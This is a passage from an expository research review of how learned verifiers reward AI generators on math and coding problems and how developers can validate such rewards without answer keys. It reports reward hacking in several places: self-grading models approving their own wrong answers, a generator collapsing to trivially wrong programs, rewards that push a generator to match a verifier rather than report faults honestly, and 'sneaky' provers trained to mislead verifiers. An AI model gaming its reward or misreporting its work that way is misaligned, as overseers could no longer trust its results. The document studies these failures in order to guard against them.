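The meta-verifier checks only the faults that an analysis reports, and it is instructed to accept an analysis that reports none, even if the proof contains obvious errors. While the verifier trains on expert-scored proofs, the experts' scores offset this, because approving a worthless proof earns no reward. The protection is weaker for a proof that deserves 0.5. A verifier that can't find the real fault earns 0.5 by approving the proof and 0 by inventing a fault, even if it guesses the right score. Meta-verification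 could therefore make the verifier somewhat more lenient on proofs with small flaws. Shao and colleagues report overall accuracy, which could hide such a change.

### Rewarding the generator for judging itself

The generator first trained with the verifier's score as its only reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked it to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find faults. They therefore had it write a proof followed by a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and rewarded both:

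$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_self is high if the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the faults it reports pass meta-verification. The table shows the reward for several cases, assuming the meta-verifier rates every analysis correctly under its instructions.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-analysis | Reward |
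| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No faults, score 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Real faults, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No faults, score 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Real faults, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No faults, score 1 | 0.00 |

A generator always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, as long as the verifier has also detected the fault. It gets the highest reward for finding and repairing the fault before finishing. But the reward depends partly on how closely the self-analysis matches the verifier's score, which may be wrong. Suppose the verifier misses a fatal flaw in a proof and gives the proof a score of 1. A generator that calls the proof perfect receives a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly reports the flaw and scores itself 0 receives 0.76. The reward therefore encourages the generator to predict the verifier's score, which is the same as being honest only when the verifier is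 right.

### Labels from repeated checking

In each round, the team trained the verifier, used it as the starting point for the generator, and then trained the generator. The improved generator wrote new proofs, and the team needed labels for them before they could retrain the verifier. At first people supplied the labels, with several of the verifier's analyses to help them find faults. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them entirely:

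1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications. The analysis stands if a majority confirm it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault stands, the label is 1. In the remaining cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

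Repeated checking helps because a verifier that usually misses a flaw may still catch it occasionally. If each pass has a 30 per cent chance of catching the flaw and the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of eight does so is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

Repetition also gives the verifier more chances to reject a valid proof. If each pass independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a fault, a valid proof gets through all eight passes with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. With 64 passes, the probability falls to about 4 per cent.

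That is why the procedure needs meta-verification. Suppose it rejects 90 per cent of invented faults and confirms 90 per cent of real ones. The chance that a pass wrongly faults a valid proof then falls to 0.5 per cent, and 96 per cent of valid proofs survive eight passes. The chance that a pass finds a real flaw and has it confirmed falls only to 27 per cent, so eight passes still expose the flaw 92 per cent of the time. Checking a reported fault is also easier than finding one, because the meta-verifier is told where to look.

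The value of k determines how cautious the labelling is. If k is 2 in this example, and every analysis that finds the flaw gives the same score, the procedure correctly labels 68 per cent of flawed proofs, wrongly labels 8 per cent as perfect and sets aside the other 24 per cent. The proofs it sets aside have flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally, and they would probably be the most useful for training it. Yang and colleagues' requirement that labels for their proof data be unanimous had a similar drawback.

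But repeated checking can't expose a flaw that the verifier never detects. Suppose a generator solves a problem in 2 per cent of 1,000 attempts, and 5 per cent of the wrong proofs have such a flaw. Even if repeated checking caught every other flaw and accepted every valid proof, it would accept 20 correct proofs and 49 wrong ones. Meta-verification can't help, because there is no reported fault for it to check. The procedure would label the 49 wrong proofs as perfect, and retraining would then make the verifier more confident in approving such proofs. Finding these flaws requires information from outside the verifier, such as the expert audits that Moya and colleagues propose.

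### Whether repeated checks are independent

The calculations above assume that each pass has an independent chance of finding the flaw. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide data for testing this assumption in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, a July 2026 benchmark of 245 proof problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. They trained a verifier to mark the answers. It makes eight passes over each proof and accepts the proof only if it judges it correct every time.

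They tested it on 94 expert-labeled proofs kept out of training. Before they added the eight-pass rule, the verifier rejected 77.0 per cent of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4 per cent of valid ones. With the rule, it rejected 85.0 per cent of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4 per cent of valid ones. If the eight passes had been independent, each with the earlier rates, it would have rejected nearly every invalid proof and accepted only about 19 per cent of valid ones.

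The rule therefore helped and hurt far less than it would have if the passes were independent. The passes mostly agree, so a proof that the verifier accepts once will usually be accepted all eight times. About 15 per cent of invalid proofs survived all eight passes. If that rate held for a generator that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, only about one accepted proof in ten would be correct. The rate may be lower on ordinary proofs, since Kong and colleagues had selected proofs on which an untrained verifier's repeated verdicts tended to disagree. With only 94 proofs, a change of two points may also come from a single proof.

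Kong and colleagues' meta-verification also differs from DeepSeek's in that the meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares the verifier's analysis with an expert's account of the same proof, so it can penalise missed flaws as well as invented ones. The verifier trained with this reward rejected 72.1 per cent of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3 per cent when the reward depended only on the verdict. This method requires an expert's analysis for each training proof. They used about 2,000 expert annotations, along with about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired on the experts' advice.

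The benchmark also suggests that Shao and colleagues were right to worry about verifiers giving correct scores for wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues tested 11 general-purpose models on 888 proofs. The average share of invalid proofs correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its explanation also agreed with the experts'. Kong and colleagues used their own verifier only to mark answers, so its value as a reward is unknown.

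### DeepSeekMath-V2's results and who graded them

Experts marked the contest proofs of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from late 2025. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad with partial credit for a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90.

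The generator produced these proofs through repeated revision. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. In each round it selected the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. A single model, the final generator, wrote and checked the proofs.

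The contest results are therefore also some evidence of how well the trained model judges hard proofs. It fully solved 20 of the 24 problems, and Shao and colleagues report that those solutions passed all 64 checks. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified real faults in its own proofs. This is encouraging because the experts' marks didn't depend on the verifier. However, with only four problems not fully solved, the model had few chances to approve a wrong proof.

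Other tests had less independent grading. On 91 in-house problems at the level of a Chinese national high-school competition, DeepSeekMath-V2 outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects, but the grader was its own final verifier. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because its generator was trained to produce proofs that such verifiers score highly, and its rivals weren't. The same verifier was used to measure how much repeated revision helped on 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 olympiad. On IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, the DeepSeek team's experts graded their own system, while the benchmark's creators provided the scores for the others.

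None of these results isolates the benefit of retraining the verifier. Shao and colleagues report no run that kept the verifier fixed after the first round, and none that compares automatic labels with human ones. They say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures. A strong starting model, the self-analysis reward and the very large search could each account for much of the performance.

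The system also doesn't test the easy-to-hard scheme, because the experts labeled proofs of olympiad problems from the same collection that the generator trained on. The last two rounds came closest to testing it, since they used no new human labels, but the verifier that did the labeling had already learned from expert scores for both proofs and analyses of proofs.

### Training one model to write and to judge

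*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to isolating the benefit of up-to-date training data. The researchers trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write programs and to judge pairs of them. One version judged programs it wrote as training went on, while the other judged programs the original model had written before training began. Each trained model then wrote several programs for every test problem and chose among them. The version trained to judge its current programs did better on all three coding benchmarks.

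That result supports using fresh solutions, but under conditions that differ from those of the easy-to-hard scheme. Test cases supplied both the true labels for every program the model judged and the reward for writing programs. The verifier's scores were never part of the generator's reward, so the generator had no direct incentive to exploit them.

The two tasks still interfered with each other, because one set of weights performed both. When judging a pair, the model gave each program a score from 1 to 10, which the team rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1. With y equal to 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for judging programs A and B was

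$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{I}\big(|v_i-y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the score is within 0.2 of the truth and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.5 gets no reward. Without the indicator, the model learned to score every program about 0.5, which always gets half the reward but doesn't distinguish better programs from worse ones.

The other, worse failure could occur when pairs were allowed to contain two wrong programs. The generator could collapse into writing empty or trivially wrong programs, because these were very easy to judge and the model earned high rewards for recognising that its own output was wrong. Singh and colleagues prevented this by using only pairs with at least one correct program. This fix relies on test cases to identify which pairs to leave out, so it can't be used on problems with no tests or known answer.

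With these protections, learning to judge also made the model better at writing programs. Its first-attempt solve rate was 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests, than that of a model trained only to write. Both models produced eight responses per training problem, but half of the jointly trained model's responses were judgments.

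Removing the independent reward is much more dangerous. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, May 2026) trains a model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points", using the model's own grades of its responses. A checklist breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, the model answers them about its own response, and the reward depends on the share of yes answers.

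Without safeguards, the model learned to answer yes to nearly everything. Its measured reward rose, but its score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses fixed rules to check whether responses follow instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 training steps. A generator with a separate verifier can raise its reward only by changing its responses. When the two share weights, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient, and the reward alone doesn't show which has happened. The model is also likely to approve its own mistakes, since whatever led it to make them may also lead it to accept them.

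When Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model as the verifier, the generator scored 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, almost exactly where it started. The verifier was too weak to improve the generator, but it didn't make it worse. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids the direct form of the problem in a similar way. Its generator starts as a copy of the verifier, but the verifier doesn't change while scoring the generator, so an update can't make it more lenient.

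Dash and colleagues added four brakes to the self-grading model:

- It answered each checklist question several times, so that one careless yes mattered less.
- It continued to train as a verifier on "gold" examples, for which the correct answers were known.
- It also trained on its recent responses, using its own repeated answers as labels. Three-quarters or more yes votes made an item a positive example, 37.5 per cent or fewer made it a negative one, and the team left out anything in between.
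- A penalty lowered the rate of yes answers on responses that hadn't passed the whole checklist.

With gold examples, a weak penalty and three votes per question, the model reached 75.6 per cent on IFEval. Adding its recent responses raised this to 76.3 per cent, and increasing the votes to eight raised it to 77.0. Each increase amounts to about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts, so it could easily be chance. The total gain of 3.1 points is also small compared with the gain from training against a stronger, separate verifier. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, as the verifier, the same generator reached 82.4 per cent in 200 steps.

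The runs with brakes lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the brakes would have prevented the collapse that Dash and colleagues measured at step 400. The gold examples supply true labels, which the method probably depends on. The labels for recent responses come from the model's own votes, so a mistake it makes consistently would become a training example, as in DeepSeek's automatic labeling.

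### Training against deliberately misleading solutions

Ordinary retraining corrects an exploit only after the generator has found it. A more ambitious approach is to train a model to find exploits, so that the verifier learns to resist them before they spread. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced this idea in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. In these games, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a more capable prover always tries to persuade it that the answer is yes. The prover is therefore helpful when the answer is yes and misleading when it is no.

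An ideal verifier never accepts a false claim, whatever message the prover sends, and accepts every true claim if the prover sends the right message. Anil and colleagues proved that reaching this ideal depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to it, and the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first and anticipates the prover's best reply, the only stable outcomes are those with an ideal verifier. A verifier retrained only on the generator's latest solutions lacks this guarantee, because its training didn't account for how the generator would respond to it.

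The experiments used toy problems. In one, each 10-by-10 image contained a small red or blue plus sign, and the verifier, which could examine only part of the image, relied on the prover to tell it where to look. A verifier can seem accurate by learning habits in the prover's messages. To rule this out, the researchers froze the verifier after training, then attacked it by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. Its precision was 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated had a precision of 0.0 against both. The verifier's training used the correct answer to every question.

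*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. A single generator earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier from the same starting point on a balanced mixture of correct and wrong solutions, including some from earlier rounds. They then reset the generator to its original weights and trained it against the new verifier.

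The verifiers became harder to fool. The team trained sneaky generators against each round's verifier, using three rewards, and counted the training steps they needed to fool it. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier pretrained with about a hundredth of the generator's compute. Two of the three attacks kept working against a verifier ten times smaller until the fifth round. The team acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete.

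Larger verifiers were generally harder to fool, but one as large as the generator didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, DeepSeekMath-V2 could have the same problem, because its generator begins each round as a copy of its verifier.

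The form of the sneaky reward also affected the results. In one variant, a solution earned a fixed penalty whenever its correctness didn't match the role, however convincing it was. The generator quickly learned to produce wrong solutions but was slower to make them convincing, and later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. The researchers hypothesize that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Their more successful reward gave the lowest reward to any solution with a below-average verifier score, so the generator had to make wrong solutions look plausible to earn more.

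A generator trained only to reach correct answers solved more problems, but its solutions became hard to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately than solutions from before training. In the verifier game, the generator improved less, but its helpful solutions stayed about as easy to judge as before training. Keeping solutions easy to judge could help in the easy-to-hard scheme, where people might need to audit solutions to problems they can't solve themselves.

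Kirchner and colleagues' method needs known answers at every stage, both to label the verifier's training data and to determine whether a solution deserves the helpful or the sneaky reward. On hard problems without known answers, nobody could tell whether a sneaky solution was wrong. A developer could still train the verifier with this method on easy problems and then use it on harder ones, which would fit the easy-to-hard scheme. But Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested only on grade-school problems, so it is unknown whether the verifier's resistance to misleading solutions carries over to harder problems.

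## How to tell whether the reward is still sound when nobody can check the answers

Every experiment that shows a verifier working beyond its training problems uses hard problems whose answers the researchers know. Sun and colleagues could count the level 4 and 5 problems their generator solved only because MATH includes the answers, and they also used answers to hard problems to choose which version of the generator to report. A developer who needs the easy-to-hard scheme doesn't have those answers and can do neither. The training records don't help much either. Moya and colleagues proved that records containing only the verifier's verdicts can look identical whether the accepted solutions are right or wrong, so checking the reward requires information from outside those records.

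### Withheld answers

When nobody can check the answers, developers usually substitute hard problems with known answers. They hide these answers from every part of training, then use them at the end to measure how often the verifier was right. When non-experts provide the training labels and experts provide the hidden answers, researchers call this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

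Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, suggest two sources of suitable tasks. One is work that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't. The other is human research completed after the model's training cutoff, so the model is less likely to have seen the result.

For First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research-level problems whose solutions they had never published and kept encrypted for a week. When the organisers tried the problems on existing models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink, they got a confident proof of every one, but experts accepted only two, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. This is a clear reason not to trust the models' confidence, but with only ten problems, the result is compatible with a true success rate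 anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

Withheld answers also become less useful if developers keep consulting them. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a generator on 100 withheld problems and keeps the best. If each version has a true accuracy of 30 per cent and the results are independent, the winner will score about 39 per cent on average, purely by luck.

A more basic weakness is that people have already solved every problem in the test. The methods needed to solve them therefore exist, and the model's training data probably covered them. An unsolved problem may need a kind of step that was missing from the verifier's training data. In Balcan and colleagues' axiom example, a verifier could pass a test built from familiar axioms and still reject every solution that used a new axiom.

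### Second opinions from other models

Huang and colleagues detected their generator's collapse by comparing the verifier's reward with scores from a reference judge, GPT-4o. The judge could be imperfect as long as its mistakes differed from the verifier's, so that the two scores diverged when the generator found an exploit. A judge that is too expensive to score millions of training solutions may still be affordable for a thousand per checkpoint. This monitoring is more informative than testing the verifier once on a fixed set, which poorly predicted how it would behave as a reward.

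On the hardest problems, the best available judge may be weaker than the generator, which makes its rejections hard to interpret. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results that OpenAI had published from an unreleased model. The response called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone doesn't show whether the judge found a real error or failed to follow a correct argument.

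Using several verifiers helps if they make independent mistakes. Suppose two verifiers each accept every correct solution and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of wrong solutions get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent do. For a generator that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of the solutions that both verifiers accept are correct if the errors are independent, but only 27 per cent are if the errors are correlated.

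A low rate of disagreement can also be misleading. The independent verifiers disagree on 18 per cent of wrong solutions, and the correlated ones disagree on 9 per cent. A developer who saw only the verdicts might trust the correlated pair more because it agrees more often, even though it lets through over five times as many wrong solutions.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect correlated errors. Models share training data and sometimes weights, and models trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases too. Errors can be dependent across a group even when no two of them are correlated, so comparing verifiers in pairs may not reveal the problem. The extreme case is asking one verifier the same question repeatedly. About 15 per cent of invalid proofs passed eight checks by Kong and colleagues' verifier.

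A second verifier is therefore most useful for detecting problems. The large gap between the two verifiers' scores in the *VeriGate* experiment was strong evidence of a problem, but close agreement would have been much weaker evidence that the solutions were correct.

### Auditing a sample

Experts can also check a random sample of the solutions that the verifier accepts. Suppose they check 60 and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all accepted solutions were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

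$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If about 60 checks turn up no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is still about 5 per cent. With no errors found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes 299 checks without an error, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

An error rate of 5 per cent would be very good on hard problems. In the earlier example of a generator that succeeds 2 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the accepted solutions were wrong, and an audit of just five would almost certainly find one of them. Small audits are good at detecting a bad reward, but passing one is only weak evidence that the reward is sound.

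The bound applies only to the pool the sample came from. If the 60 checks are spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, the hardest level gets 12, and its upper bound is 22 per cent. Related solutions also make an audit less informative. If the 60 solutions consist of 30 pairs, and the two solutions in each pair share any errors, they count as 30 checks, and the bound rises to about 9.5 per cent.

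The pool of accepted solutions also changes during training. An exploit used in one accepted solution in 1,000 has only a 6 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 60. If the odds that an accepted solution uses the exploit grow by 10 per cent per iteration, half of the accepted solutions will use it about 73 iterations later. A developer who audits every 100 iterations could miss the whole rise.

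These figures assume that the experts never miss an error. If they catch only half the errors, the upper bound after 60 clean checks doubles to almost 10 per cent. If they always miss a certain kind of error, checking a larger sample won't reveal it.

Experts find model-written proofs hard to check. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that overstate results from the literature or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. OpenAI entered First Proof and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Experts took time to settle whether its entries were correct, and reviewers later judged that one proof the company had been confident about was incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

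Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss, just as training against a fixed verifier leaves the errors that the verifier misses. Training the generator against a verifier that learned from human labels could also leave mainly the errors that people miss, even if the auditors play no part in training.

### Formal proofs of some of the solutions

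Software such as Lean can check a formal proof without an expert. But if only some solutions have formal proofs, it is hard to know what the results of checking them imply about the other solutions.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The accounts of the release don't say that OpenAI used a learned verifier to train the model, so the manuscripts aren't evidence for or against the easy-to-hard scheme. But their readers are in much the same position as the scheme's developers, because they have hundreds of claimed solutions and no answer key.

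About 42 per cent of the main results in the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

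Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Three withdrawals out of 722 don't imply an error rate of 0.4 per cent, because the results checked weren't a random sample. Mathematicians tend to start with the results that interest them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and considered only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

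A developer can't judge the other results from the formally proved ones either. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 proofs and Lean confirms 42 of them. The other 58 may include correct proofs that nobody has translated into Lean yet and proofs that couldn't be translated because they were wrong. Without further information, the share of correct proofs could be anywhere from 42 to 100 per cent. To test the verifier, a developer would have to first choose a random sample, then try to formalise every proof in it and count the failures. Even then, a failed translation wouldn't prove that the original was wrong.

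Formalisation may be fast enough to make this practical. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid equations, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Where formalisation works, developers could also use Lean as the reward and would need a learned verifier less.

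A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. (The paper isn't one of the 722 manuscripts.) Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the Lean code proves the theorem, it can't show whether a verifier that reads prose was right to accept the written argument.

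Lean can also confirm a theorem that is weaker than what people claim it shows. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, argues that the formal result establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. According to a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists who assessed the pure Yang–Mills material mainly compared the Lean statements with the claims made in words, rather than with the original question.

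### Whether anyone can validate the transfer

All these tests use problems or solutions that someone or something can check. Bowkis and colleagues ask what justifies trusting a model on the rest, focusing on AI agents that do AI safety research. They distinguish a true task, which developers want done but can't easily judge, from a training proxy, which is similar but easier to judge. For example, developers may want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. They could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but good predictions wouldn't show that it could design a better test. If nobody can judge performance on the true task, developers can't directly measure whether training on the proxy improved it.

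One reply that Bowkis and colleagues consider is that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will produce skills that carry over to uncheckable ones. For example, models already write well, although good writing has no answer key. They respond that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train that skill more directly. We can therefore learn little from this example about tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

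Researchers might learn to predict generalization from theory and experiments, and would then no longer need to judge the true task. Scalable oversight could also help them judge it, through methods such as debate between models or breaking the task into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues regard both as open research problems. Some parts of a divided task may still be difficult to judge, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are correlated.

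The argument applies less strongly to mathematics, because it concerns "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard of success. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a "crisp" task. A disputed proof is either correct or not, and experts or Lean may eventually establish which. For much of mathematics, validating a verifier on hard problems is therefore slow and expensive but possible in principle. Validation is harder in medicine or research planning, where even experts may disagree about what a good answer is.

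The case for trusting transfer depends on measured trends. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, for example, still held far beyond the range of the data they had used to choose it. A developer could measure a verifier's error rate at levels 1 to 3, predict it at levels 4 and 5, and check the prediction against withheld answers. If such predictions kept succeeding as the gap between measured and predicted levels widened, they would be evidence about the next gap. Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend simulated tests of generalization on completed research.

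Published defences of relying on such trends for a verifier are hard to find. The closest may be an online comment by Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors. He guessed that training on an easy-to-verify task would take 3 to 10 times as many samples to match the effect of training directly on a similar hard-to-verify task. If that is right, developers can make up the difference by using more samples. But he gave no data, and he was discussing generalization in reinforcement learning, not the accuracy of verifiers.

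Even a smooth trend in a verifier's error rate can leave a lot of uncertainty about its errors on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts 0.5 per cent of wrong solutions at level 1, 1 per cent at level 2 and 2 per cent at level 3. An exponential curve and a quadratic curve both fit these figures exactly, but the exponential predicts 8 per cent at level 5 and the quadratic predicts 5.5 per cent. Neither curve accounts for a sudden change when problems start to need unfamiliar concepts. Kordi and colleagues' generators transferred well only to nearby levels of difficulty.

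The developer also needs a measure of difficulty that works for unsolved problems. Kordi and colleagues' measure requires the answers. People can rate difficulty without them, but their ratings are a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model. The developer may therefore not know how much harder a problem is than those in the measured range.

A formal guarantee of accuracy still requires answers to check against. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of trained generators in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The bounds are tighter when the change made by training takes fewer bits to describe, so the researchers compressed it to between about 3,400 and 8,000 bits. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy,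 but the guarantees apply only to new problems from the same distribution as the training problems.

For that case they proved a separate theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, a generator's expected reward R on the new kind of problem satisfies

$$R \ge \hat R - \Delta\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here R̂ is the average reward measured on m problems of the new kind with n attempts at each, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. With their 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each, rewards of 0 or 1 and δ at 0.05, the guaranteed reward is 2.4 percentage points below the measured one. The formula accounts for sampling error and includes nothing about the original training problems. To use it, the developer has to test the generator on the new problems first.

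The theorem also assumes a "labeled OOD oracle", meaning that the reward function can already score solutions to the new problems. This was reasonable for the team's rewards, which came from rules such as matching a stored answer or running a program's tests. A developer could put a learned verifier's score into the same formula, and the mathematics would still hold, but the guarantee would then cover the verifier's score rather than correctness. A generator that had learned to exploit the verifier would get a strong guarantee even if its answers were wrong.

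Zhu and colleagues' results across subjects show why the labels matter. They tested each of their four trained generators on the other three subjects, and in nine of the twelve combinations the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the original model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge by 25.9 points, but after training on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below the original model's. The team could tell these cases apart because they could reliably score answers in every subject.
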